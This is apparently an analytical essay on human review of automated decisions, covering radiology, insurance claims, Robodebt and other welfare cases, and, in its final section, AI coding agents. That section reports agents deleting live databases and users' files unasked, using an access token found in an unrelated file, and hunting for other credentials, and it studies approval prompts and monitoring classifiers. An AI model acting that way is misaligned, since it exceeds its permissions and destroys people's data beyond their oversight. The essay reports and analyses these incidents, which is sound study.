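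Researchers have also begun to test advice from large language models. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the concern that these models' fluent, assured writing may worsen automation bias, but found no study that had tested this directly. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation in which radiology residents receive a numerical risk estimate and an explicit interpretation from the AI, which is sometimes wrong. It counts an answer as automation bias if it matches the AI's wrong suggestion. This leaves out mistakes unrelated to the AI, but it still includes residents who would have made the same mistake alone, so the measure needs a comparison with residents who received no advice.

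### Reviews that improve on the output

An AI suggestion can also help a reviewer notice something they missed. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents rated mammograms and then reassessed them after seeing AI output. They gave a fairly even mix of reasons for changing a category: the AI had pointed out something they had missed, they trusted it more than their own first judgement, or they had another or unclear reason. The final rating rests on evidence if the resident looks at the image again and finds a real abnormality, but if the resident simply defers to the AI, it is the AI's rating recorded under the resident's name.

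When residents changed their confidence but not the category, the main reason was trust in the AI. This reassurance can be misleading, because a resident who becomes more confident without finding anything new in the image has mostly counted the AI's opinion twice.

Asking reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the output would preserve some of this independence. Auditors could also use these records to see how often reviewers changed their minds and whether they were right to. But someone would have to do the full task each time, which removes much of the saving from automation. An organisation could limit the extra work by doing this only for a random sample and for the decisions that are hardest to reverse.

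In the successful reviews, the reviewer had something to check the output against. The Citigroup trader had a second system and an expected figure, and the outside doctor had van Terheyden's medical record. The very experienced aneurysm readers had the scan and the skill to interpret it. Inexperienced readers looked at the same scans but followed the AI much more often, so the information is of limited use to a reviewer who lacks that skill.

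### When the law treats an output as the decision

A company can present a nominal review as a human decision, and courts and legislators have to decide whether to accept this. Patients sued Cigna in California over its PxDx system, partly because Cigna's insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna replied that its medical directors did make the decisions, because they were using the system.

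The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected this reading in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The judge held that the plan's wording clearly ruled out letting an algorithm decide while a doctor merely "pushes the button". He also reasoned that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on each request cannot even oversee the algorithm.

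This ruling decided whether the case could continue, and at that stage the judge had to assume that the patients' allegations were true. He dismissed their claims for unpaid benefits because they had not identified the plan terms that covered their treatment. Three of the six, including the first named plaintiff, also lost their claims about PxDx itself, because Cigna produced evidence that it had not used PxDx on them and they offered no evidence to the contrary. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides were still collecting evidence in August 2026, and the court had set a trial for November 2027.

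Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as explicit consent, which come with a right to human intervention and to contest the decision. A decision with real human involvement falls outside the article, which gives companies a reason to add a reviewer.

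In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice limited this loophole in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA scored people on how likely they were to repay loans, and a bank had refused credit to one of the people it scored. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the bank made the decision. The court ruled that the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, people could be left without legal protection, because the agency would have made no decision and the bank could not explain the score.

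It is hard to say how strongly a lender has to rely on a score before the score effectively determines the decision. A bank that refuses 95 per cent of applicants with low scores may be following the score blindly or may have examined each application and agreed. A better test would look only at low-scoring applicants whose other records contradict the score. If the bank refuses nearly all of these too, the score is determining its decisions. Dratsch and colleagues used the same logic when they planted wrong suggestions, since agreeing with a correct output doesn't show that a reviewer checked it.

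European data protection authorities add in their guidance on Article 22 that a token gesture does not count as human involvement. The reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. These requirements cover three of the five conditions for a useful challenge but omit time and freedom from penalties, the two that Cigna's doctors would most obviously have lacked even with full access to patients' files.

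The EU's AI Act also regulates the system's design. Under Article 14, people must be able to oversee a high-risk AI system effectively, which includes understanding its limits, staying aware of automation bias, overriding its outputs and stopping it. For most uses of remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an article in the National Law Review, reports that the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type.

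Requiring two people to confirm a match helps less if both have seen the same AI output, because that output can influence both of them even if they work separately.

In September 2026 California banned employers from relying on AI alone to fire someone. An employer could try to satisfy the ban by having a manager sign each dismissal, so its effect will depend on what courts accept as a human decision. The Cigna ruling suggests that a signature may not be enough, although the court was interpreting an insurance plan, not an employment law.

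### Whether oversight rules make matters worse

Some critics think that requirements for human review do harm because they legitimise systems that nobody is really checking. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argued that people are mostly unable to do the oversight such policies expect of them, and that the policies give a false sense of security that makes flawed algorithms easier to adopt. The experiments on radiologists support his first claim. If trained specialists correct between 20 and 46 per cent of wrong suggestions, a law that assumes reviewers will catch errors is too optimistic.

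A nominal reviewer can also draw blame away from the organisation that designed the process. In the Citigroup case, however, the regulators identified the trader's typing error as the immediate cause but fined the firm for its missing limits, badly designed pop-up and ineffective monitoring. The Prudential Regulation Authority considered these failings more serious because it had repeatedly warned the firm about its trading controls since 2018. A regulator with less technical knowledge, or one that had not given such warnings, might have blamed only the trader.

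Defenders of the rules can reply that a promise of human review gives people something to enforce. The patients suing Cigna had a case about PxDx because their plans and California law both required a qualified person to decide. If the plans had openly stated that software would deny claims, and the law had allowed it, spending 1.2 seconds on each denial would have violated neither. On this view, when review is only nominal, the requirement should be enforced rather than dropped.

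Enforcement is expensive for small decisions, though, because a real review may cost more than the amount at stake. An insurer could pay all such claims, as Cigna once did for the nerve test, or admit that software issues the denials and make them easy to reverse. Either choice is more honest than paying doctors to sign batches of denials. The second would also tell patients that no doctor has looked at their case, which might encourage more of them to appeal.

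Where a law requires review, a regulator needs a way to tell whether it works. The share of outputs that reviewers override is a poor measure, since a rate near zero could mean an excellent system or an inattentive reviewer. The time spent on each output is a better measure, but a reviewer can spend five minutes on a file without understanding it. Green proposed requiring agencies to show that their form of oversight works before they rely on it. An organisation could do this by planting known errors among the outputs and stopping any that reviewers approve from taking effect. If the reviewers miss all 30 planted errors, they almost certainly catch fewer than one error in ten, because reviewers who caught 10 per cent would miss all 30 only about 4 per cent of the time. A court could reasonably treat a decision approved by such reviewers as automated.

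## Benefit and debt decisions enforced before they can be contested

A reviewer should check an output before it takes effect. Benefit agencies often act first and leave the person affected to find the error. The process can take months, but that time loosens the coupling only if somebody can use it to stop the action. A person who has to disprove a debt may lack the evidence. Even if she succeeds, the officials who could halt the whole system may never hear of it, or may ignore it.

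### How Robodebt turned an average into a debt

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government ran an automated scheme known as Robodebt to recover supposed overpayments from people who had received social security. Most of this account comes from the Federal Court of Australia's judgment in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), which quotes at length from the royal commission into the scheme.

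A person's benefit depended on their earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office's income figures covered longer periods. The scheme averaged these figures over the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the average was higher, the scheme identified a possible overpayment.

In a hypothetical case, a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of a year and claims no benefits. She then loses her job, and for the next 13 fortnights she receives benefits and correctly reports earning nothing. Averaging spreads her A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights, so she seems to have earned A$1,000 in each. The table assumes a simplified benefit of A$550 a fortnight, which falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150.

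| Per fortnight | First half of the year | Second half of the year |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Benefit paid | None claimed | A$550 |
| Earnings after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due on the averaged earnings | None claimed | A$125 |
| Apparent overpayment | A$0 | A$425 |

Over 13 fortnights the apparent debt is A$5,525. The true debt is zero.

Averaging gives the right answer for people with steady incomes. Someone who claimed benefits all year and earned between A$900 and A$1,100 every fortnight would have no false debt. But someone who claimed all year and alternated between earning nothing and A$2,000 would be entitled to A$550 and nothing in alternate fortnights, an average of A$275. The averaged income would justify only A$125. Unemployed people often move in and out of casual work, so the method was least accurate for many of the people the government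 used it on.

### The burden of disproving a debt

An average could have been a reasonable lead for an investigator. Instead, the scheme required the recipient to explain the discrepancy, and if she did not provide enough information, it determined that she owed a debt. The government then recovered the money from later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts.

To explain the discrepancy, a recipient might need payslips from an employer she had left long before. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that some people could not respond at all because of disadvantage, disability or distress. Markers on some government files should have excluded vulnerable people from the scheme or given them more help, but the markers often lapsed and staff applied them inconsistently. Private debt collectors also had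 incentives to mention the enforcement powers people faced if they did not pay.

If 70 per cent of people with a false debt receive and understand the letter, half of those can still get their payslips, and 80 per cent of those convince the agency of the error, only 28 per cent escape the debt. A longer deadline might give more people time to ask for help, but it would not recover payslips from a business that has closed.

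The outcome when a person doesn't reply therefore matters more than the deadline. If silence had meant no debt, none of these false debts would have gone through. The government would also have lost some genuine debts unless it asked employers for fortnightly figures, an expense the scheme avoided by making recipients do the work.

The same average could also lead to a penalty. According to passages of the royal commission's report reproduced by the campaign group Self-Employed Australia, officials' internal legal advice seemed to be based on the assumption that anyone with an averaged debt must have failed to report a change in income. A penalty required strong evidence of that failure, but the average was not even good evidence of the debt.

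The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,070 each. It collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

### Warnings that did not stop the scheme

The government had received legal warnings before the scheme began. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that the law required officials to consider actual fortnightly income, so averaging might not comply. The department's policy staff added that the resulting debts might be wrong. In February 2015 the Department of Human Services, which had proposed the scheme, told ministers that Social Services thought the scheme needed a change in the law.

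By 3 March, officials had drafted a proposal for Cabinet stating that no new legislation was necessary. They did not mention averaging and falsely wrote that the way of assessing income would not change. The government expected the wider package to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through this measure. The royal commission found that Scott Morrison, then minister for social services, knew of the earlier advice and allowed Cabinet to be misled by not asking why that advice had apparently changed. Morrison has rejected the commission's findings against him.

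Recipients who appealed often won. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal rejected averaging as a basis for debts in numerous cases, starting in 2016 according to Bill Shorten in *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*. Shorten was a minister in the rival party's government when he gave this account. But the Department of Human Services "felt free to reject the reasoning" in these rulings, the commission said in a passage quoted in The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. Neither department appealed to the tribunal's second tier, where the cases would have become public. The government could therefore lose a case, drop that one debt and keep collecting from everyone else.

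A ruling that income averaging cannot prove a debt removes the basis for every debt that rests on averaging alone, whereas a recipient who produces her payslips corrects only her own. One such ruling should therefore have been enough to make officials stop and check. The commission recommended a system for identifying tribunal cases that raise significant legal questions and bringing them to departments' attention.

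By the end of 2016 the Robodebt scheme was under heavy public criticism, according to a summary of the Royal Commission's report on it. The commission concluded that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality were apparent by the beginning of 2017, and that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised it then. The government continued it for almost three more years.

One could object that the cause was indifference rather than tight coupling. Officials had about five years between the first legal advice and the end of the scheme, far longer than the operators at Texas City had to notice their mistake. If officials were determined to ignore the warnings, more time would not have helped.

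This objection is right about why the scheme lasted so long. But coupling helps explain how much harm it did in that time, because the government could take a person's money without first proving that she owed it. If it had needed to prove each disputed debt to a tribunal before collecting it, officials who ignored the legal advice would have kept losing cases before those people had paid anything.

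### Repayment and compensation

In 2020 the government agreed to settle a class action and reduced to zero all debts that relied on averaging. The Federal Court approved a settlement of about A$112 million in 2021. The royal commission, set up in 2022, published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants had never seen. These supported a new claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was.

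The two sides settled again, and the Federal Court of Australia approved the new agreement in June 2026. The government will pay up to A$548.5 million on top of the first settlement, including up to A$475 million in compensation, more than four times the compensation in the first. The claim against the officials never went to trial, but the documents behind it probably explain much of the increase. Recipients had negotiated the first settlement without the government's records of what it knew.

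About 125,000 people have registered for the settlement, according to The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026). They will receive an average of about A$3,500 each after A$35 million goes to the company that funded part of the litigation, or more if some turn out to be ineligible. People who paid a debt based wholly on averaging can choose a fixed A$1,750 without providing evidence of loss. Those who want more must apply for an individual assessment. The last payments from these assessments should arrive by the end of July 2028, 13 years after the scheme began.

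The New Daily puts the cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. This is about the sum of the unlawful debts and the two settlements, so it probably includes about A$1 billion in debts that the government never collected. The two settlements together cost about A$660 million, which is a better measure of what the government lost beyond refunding the debts it had collected.

Some of the harm is irreversible. According to the judgment, there are many documented cases of deaths connected to these debts, and the new settlement covers some bereaved people who became mentally ill as a result. In the loss formula with reversal, r may be close to 1 for the money but is zero for a death, so a single average for both would hide the most serious harm.

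### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Robodebt mostly produced debts, but the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency used a computer to accuse people of fraud. It used the computer both to identify fraud cases and to assess penalties, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). The agency stopped deciding cases automatically in August 2015.

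Fraud is harder to prove than an overpayment because it requires evidence of intent. If an employer and a claimant report different earnings, at least one of them is wrong, but a computer that only compares their records cannot determine which one, or whether anyone lied.

The agency later re-examined about 28,000 fraud findings from 2013 to 2015. By May 2017 it had reversed about 47.5 per cent of those it had reviewed that year, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). If the same share applied to all 28,000, about 13,300 findings would have been wrong. The 47.5 per cent rate covers both findings the computer made alone and those involving staff, so the rate for fully automatic findings could have been higher. The agency was also judging its own decisions, which might have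 made it slower to admit errors.

Former claimants sued the agency over the system, called the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). They alleged unlawful collection and a violation of due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure before the state takes someone's property. The Michigan Court of Appeals (2019) considered the due process claim. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court allowed the claimants to seek damages.

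The state had earlier tried to end the case by arguing that the claimants had missed a six-month deadline to sue. Gongwer reported that the Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument. The state's position would have given people six months to find a lawyer and sue, while the agency was still reviewing its own findings almost two years after it switched off the automatic decisions.

### The Dutch childcare allowance

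In the Netherlands, tens of thousands of parents wrongly had to repay childcare allowances, often amounting to tens of thousands of euros. An algorithm, which people often blame for this, was only one of several causes.

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to score applications by their risk of error. One of its inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, a use of nationality that the country's data protection authority later ruled discriminatory. Officials examined the applications with the highest scores, so the model affected which parents came under suspicion, but it did not calculate debts or order anyone to repay.

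Officials also stopped payments without relying on the model. In 2014 they cut off more than 200 families who used the same childminding agency, because they suspected the agency of fraud. The families then had to prove that they were entitled to the money.

The size of the debts came mainly from how officials and judges read the law. Parents had to pay part of the childcare costs, and those who could not prove that they had paid their full share could lose the whole allowance. For example, a parent with costs of €12,000 might receive an allowance of €10,000 and have to pay the remaining €2,000. If she could document paying only €1,500 of that share, she could have to repay the entire €10,000. The highest administrative court accepted this approach until October 2019.

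Removing nationality from the model would have made the selection of parents fairer, but the selected parents would have faced the same debts. Reducing the allowance in proportion to the missing payment would have protected every parent whose missing payment was small, regardless of how they came under suspicion. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

### A hearing before the payment stops

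In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court ruled that New York City had to hold a hearing before it cut off a person's welfare payments. The city had let recipients object in writing beforehand, but gave them a full hearing only after the payments stopped. The Court reasoned that an eligible person might have nothing to live on while waiting for that hearing. The ruling also required the city to give reasons, let recipients present their case in person and question witnesses, and have an impartial official decide.

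A hearing before benefits are cut off allows time to correct errors before they cause harm, but the government meanwhile continues to pay people who turn out to be ineligible and may never get the money back.

Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Court decided that disability benefits did not require a full hearing first. It set out a test that weighs three things:

- the private interest at stake, meaning what the person stands to lose;
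- the risk that the existing procedure will take it away wrongly, and how much an extra safeguard would reduce this risk;
- the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard.

The Court reasoned that disability benefits did not depend on poverty, that officials decided most cases from written medical reports, and that a person who won later would receive back pay. George Eldridge, who brought the case, had meanwhile lost his home to foreclosure, as a dissenting judge pointed out, and back pay would not have undone the foreclosure.

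The risk of error was also hard to measure. The reversal rates offered to the Court ranged from 3.3 per cent of all decisions to 58.6 per cent of those appealed at one stage. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the higher figure overstates the error rate. The lower one counts every unchallenged decision as correct. An agency could get a better estimate by re-examining a random sample of its decisions, including those nobody appealed.

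Judges do not reduce the test to arithmetic, but a simple version shows how the factors combine. A safeguard is worth its cost if

d × L > C,

where d is the reduction in the probability of a wrongful loss, L is the harm that such a loss does, and C is the cost of the safeguard per case, including any payments to ineligible people during the wait.

### The test applied to Robodebt

American constitutional law does not apply in Australia, but the same test can be used to judge Robodebt's design.

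The private interest was large because the average claim of A$4,070 equals about five or six standard fortnightly unemployment payments at 2025 rates, and people who rely on those payments already live below the poverty line.

The risk of error was very high, because a debt that rested only on averaging had no legal basis. Fortnightly payslips from the employer would also have been an effective extra safeguard, because they would have shown directly whether the person had earned money while on benefits. The tax office's total could not show this, even if it was accurate.

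Under Robodebt, the government had a weak interest in acting immediately, because it had already made the payments and waiting for a hearing would only have delayed collection. New York, by contrast, risked losing more money every month that it kept paying people before their hearings.

If a hearing cost A$500, a figure invented for illustration, hearings would be worthwhile if they prevented a wrongful debt in more than about 12 per cent of cases, counting only the average debt as harm. Hearings for all 433,000 people would have cost about A$217 million, but there would probably have been far fewer hearings, because the government would have had no reason to bring cases it could not prove.

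All three factors therefore favour a hearing before collection. But hearings held only on request would not have been enough, since people who could not answer a letter might not have asked for one. The agency would have had to prove its case even if the recipient stayed silent. It would also have had to apply what it learned from hearings to other cases, because the tribunal had already ruled against averaging in Robodebt hearings and the government continued the scheme anyway.

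### Jobseeker payments cancelled under an old rule

Australia made a related mistake after Robodebt ended. Unemployed people there must complete tasks such as attending appointments and applying for jobs. Under the Targeted Compliance Framework, those who repeatedly fail to do so without a good reason collect demerit points and can enter a "penalty zone". A third failure in that zone led to cancellation, which meant going at least four weeks without payment and having to reapply.

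Until April 2022, the law said that officials "must" impose the penalty if the person had no reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may" so that officials could decide whether to cancel the payment. An official might, for example, let a person keep her payment if she missed a morning appointment but attended that afternoon. But nobody changed the software. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) explains that the software still cancelled the payment as soon as an official recorded that a person had no reasonable excuse.

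The error came from assumptions that several teams shared. Policy staff at the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) thought the department's lawyers understood the automation, and the lawyers thought the policy staff understood the effect of the new wording. Services Australia, the agency that makes the payments, had asked for details about the removal of "must" and described a meeting on it as "critically important", but it seems to have accepted DEWR's assurance that nothing would change. In another common-cause failure, its later quality checks were unlikely to catch the error, because they looked for decisions that the law did not support and staff believed that automatic cancellation was lawful.

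Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023 while advising on something else. DEWR took almost six weeks to formally ask for advice, received a draft in March 2024 and paused the cancellations in July. The Commonwealth Ombudsman was unsure whether the department should have stopped as soon as it heard of the risk, but concluded that it should have acted quickly once it had the draft.

By then the system had made 985 unlawful cancellations, affecting 964 people, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). That is about 36 a month, so at a constant rate about 360 would have happened in the ten months after the warning. The pause did not cover cancellations under a different section of the law, which affected 45 more people before the department stopped those too.

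Harm could begin before cancellation. Between April 2022 and July 2024, Services Australia investigated 18,170 alleged failures by people in the penalty zone and rejected 27 per cent of them, about 4,900, after talking to the person concerned. The most common reasons were illness and confusion about the requirement. The system had suspended payments immediately, before these conversations, whereas people outside the penalty zone first had five business days to explain themselves.

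The people closest to losing their income therefore had the least time to contest an error. The Ombudsman recommended that the government consider giving them the same five days. The balancing test supports this, because the wait would cost the government very little and about one in four suspensions followed an alleged failure that was not upheld after a phone call.

DEWR decided to compensate only people who would have kept their payments if an official had properly used the discretion. By 1 December 2025 it had recommended compensation for 651 of the 964. If DEWR applied its rule consistently, these figures suggest that an official's judgement would also have changed the outcome for about two-thirds of them.

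By then the government had paid 604 people an average of about A$1,445 each, roughly what they would have received in benefits over the four weeks. Those who had also borrowed money or paid late fees had to make a separate claim and, as with Robodebt, supply the proof themselves, sometimes with evidence from three years earlier. The Ombudsman called this unfair because the agencies had made the error.

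In December 2025 the government announced further changes in DEWR's *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). It planned to have officials consider each person's circumstances, including the risk of homelessness or domestic violence, before any decision to reduce or cancel a payment during 2026. Reductions and cancellations would stay paused until the department could show that the process was lawful. The announcement did not mention the immediate suspensions. If these continue, people in the penalty zone may get a more careful final decision but will still have to argue their case without an income.

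## AI agents with permission to carry out their own decisions

An AI agent can take actions that nobody listed in advance, whereas the software that wrongly cancelled jobseekers' payments could take only the actions its programmers had written into it. An agent is a large language model connected to tools, which are programs that run code, change files or send commands to other services. The model writes a "tool call", which is text that names a tool and what to do with it. The surrounding software carries out the call and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then writes the next call.

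When a chatbot misdescribes a computer system, the user can question the answer before acting on it, but an agent that makes the same mistake may act on it within seconds in its next tool call. The possible damage depends largely on the agent's credentials, the passwords and access keys that determine what it can do in other systems.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS sells software that car-rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database. Most of the known details come from founder Jer Crane's account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

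The agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate setup for testing, when it encountered a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. To do this it needed an access token, a string of characters that works like a password for programs, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. Staff had created the token to add and remove web domains, without realising that it could also delete storage.

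The agent then sent Railway a single command through its API, the interface that programs use to control the service. The API deleted the volume in nine seconds without requiring confirmation. The volume contained the live database and, according to Crane, the backups.

Crane wrote that every Railway token had unlimited powers. Abdelwahab, giving the provider's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writes that customers could already limit a token to one project or environment, but that the process of creating one did not make this choice obvious. On either account, PocketOS had left a token in that file without knowing how much access it gave. A token limited to the staging environment would probably have kept the agent away from live data.

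Reports differ on how much data PocketOS got back. Techzine reported that the company could not fully recover the last few months. This matches Crane's post of 25 April, when he had restored a three-month-old backup. But Railway later recovered the database, and Abdelwahab states that PocketOS is running again "with all their data". Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces a message of 27 April in which Crane confirms the recovery. Railway had a reason to play down the loss, but Crane, who had already contacted lawyers, did not, so PocketOS probably lost no data permanently.

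The recovery was possible because Railway keeps off-site copies of customers' storage in case of disaster. The deletion command also made the backups look unavailable on Railway's website, so Crane spent more than 30 hours not knowing whether they still existed. The data was restored on Monday, too late to help his customers on Saturday, when people arrived to collect rental cars and there was no record of who they were.

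PocketOS may also have been lucky in what the agent deleted. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a thread on Railway's forum, a customer who had deleted data inside a database asked for the same recovery. Someone replied that the cases were very different because PocketOS's agent had deleted a whole volume, which Railway has safeguards against. Deleting the volume, though more drastic, may therefore have been easier to reverse than deleting data inside a database.

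### The agent's explanation afterwards

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. Crane called this a confession. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advised readers to be cautious about details that came from the chatbot.

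The caution is justified, because the explanation is another output of the same model. By then, the model's input probably included the rules, the deletion command and a question implying that something had gone wrong. A model with that input would probably produce a confession, whatever had led to the command. In the terms used for the 1983 alarm, the confession has a likelihood ratio close to one, so it is hardly evidence of the cause.

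The agent's log would be better evidence because it could show which files the agent opened and whether it looked up the volume before deleting it. Researchers could also recreate the situation many times, changing one detail each time, and count how often the agent deletes the volume.

The confession quotes two of the agent's rules. The first is never to guess, and the second is never to run destructive git commands unless the user asks for them. Crane concludes that the agent violated every safety rule it had, but the second rule, read literally, did not cover deleting a storage volume, because git is a program that tracks versions of code. A human engineer would have seen that the reason for the rule applied to storage too.

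### Deletions without a stray token

PocketOS's loss depended on a misplaced token, but later cases did not. In July 2026, users reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had deleted their files. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the team behind OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, said that most of the deletions happened when users had turned on full-access mode without a sandbox to restrict what the agent could reach and without automatic review of its commands (quoted in Willison, 2026).

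The agent was trying to set up a temporary folder by changing HOME, a setting that holds the location of the user's personal folder, and then deleted the personal folder by mistake. Sottiaux does not say exactly how, but a command to delete whatever HOME points to would delete the personal folder instead of the temporary one if the change had not worked. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports that OpenAI knew of only "a handful" of cases but thought the deletions should not happen even in an unprotected mode.

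OpenAI had seen a similar mistake in its own tests. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* reports that a user approved the deletion of three named virtual machines (simulated computers). The agent could not find them, so it picked three others without asking and deleted the work on them.

In a case from September 2026, according to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, a developer told Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to work on copies of his files and leave the originals alone. The test area contained 614 Windows "junctions", which look like ordinary folders but point to another location. When the agent cleaned up, it followed them to the originals and deleted 48,218 live files in under two minutes. It also destroyed the stored versions that could have restored them. The account comes from a single Reddit post that has since disappeared, so it is weaker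 evidence than OpenAI's admission.

In each case the agent misidentified what it was deleting, treating live storage as test storage, a personal folder as a temporary one, or originals as copies. The deletion commands worked correctly, as expected from Leveson's account of accidents.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* distinguishes two errors that the PocketOS agent seems to have combined. One is "overeager" behaviour, in which an agent pursues the user's goal by means the user would not have approved. The other is an honest mistake about how far an action's effects will reach. Anthropic's own incident log includes a case similar to the first half of the PocketOS sequence, in which an agent failed to log in to a service and began searching settings and files for other tokens.

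### How many agent actions are irreversible

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimated how often agents take irreversible actions, which individual cases like these cannot show. It used a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made by customers' agents using Anthropic's models, mostly in late 2025 and early 2026. Claude classified each call and judged 0.8 per cent to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80 per cent of all the calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, and 73 per cent seemed to have a person involved in some way. Anthropic found that Claude tended to report human involvement where there was none, so the true share is probably below 73 per cent.

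Even if only a small share of calls are irreversible, they can affect many tasks, because agents make calls in long sequences. If each call has a 0.8 per cent chance of being irreversible, independently of the others, an agent that makes 100 calls has a 55 per cent chance of taking at least one irreversible action. In practice, such actions probably cluster in certain jobs, so many long tasks will have none and some will have dozens. Most irreversible actions will also be correct. For example, when an agent emails a customer, somebody usually wanted that email sent.

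The 0.8 per cent may exclude some of the most dangerous calls. Claude judged each call from the surrounding text, the same information the agent had. If that text describes a live volume as test storage, a command to delete it can look harmless to both.

### What happens when people have to approve each step

Claude Code originally asked users to approve each command that could change something. In Anthropic's engineering data, users accepted 93 per cent of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97 per cent. Most commands are safe and deserve approval, so neither figure proves that users were careless.

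Anthropic also planted errors, as Dratsch and colleagues did with radiologists. It hired 1,053 testers through a research company and gave them coding work. Partway through, the researchers replaced one approval request with one for a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Only 143, or 13.6 per cent, refused the command. Anthropic's classifier, a model that decides whether to block an agent's commands, blocked it in 937 of the same 1,053 cases, or 89 per cent.

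Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed 6 that they refused. The remaining figures in the table follow from these.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Using both checks would have stopped 943 commands, only 6 more than the classifier alone. If the testers' and the classifier's mistakes had been independent, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands the classifier allowed. The commands the classifier missed were therefore probably harder for people to spot too, which makes human review less effective as a backup than it is overall.

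Repetition made the testers less likely to refuse dangerous commands. They refused about 17 per cent early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Asking for approval only before irreversible actions would reduce the repetition. If those actions make up 0.8 per cent of tool calls, a user would see about 8 requests in every 1,000 calls. But testers missed more than 80 per cent of dangerous commands even early in a session, so fewer requests would not be enough.

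The testers also had less reason to be careful than a developer protecting a real database. Anthropic was testing its own product, and it used the results to justify making the classifier the default for most individual and team accounts in August 2026. Even so, the gap between 14 and 89 per cent is too large for a modest difference in motivation to explain.

Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. The company examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the classifier. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The safety systems may also have flagged harmless sessions more often in one group than in the other, which would make the percentages differ even if harm was equally common in both.

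According to the August figures, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. The February study found that new users approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users were monitoring the agent instead of approving each step.

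Monitoring works well when an agent goes wrong slowly, but it is less useful against a single destructive command. If an observer takes 20 seconds on average to notice a bad command, and the agent sends it one second after displaying it, the simple detection model gives a 5 per cent chance of stopping it in time.

### How often agents ask first

An agent can also stop on its own to ask the user for something. In a sample of 500,000 completed Claude Code turns, Anthropic found that 11 per cent of the agent's stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting, and another 12 per cent were to request missing credentials or access. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones.

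These percentages show why the agent stops, not how often it stops when it should. If an agent faces 1,000 destructive steps and asks before 100 of them, those requests could make up 11 per cent of its stops or any other share, depending on how often it stops for other reasons. To measure its caution, researchers would also have to count the destructive steps it took without asking. Anthropic warns that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

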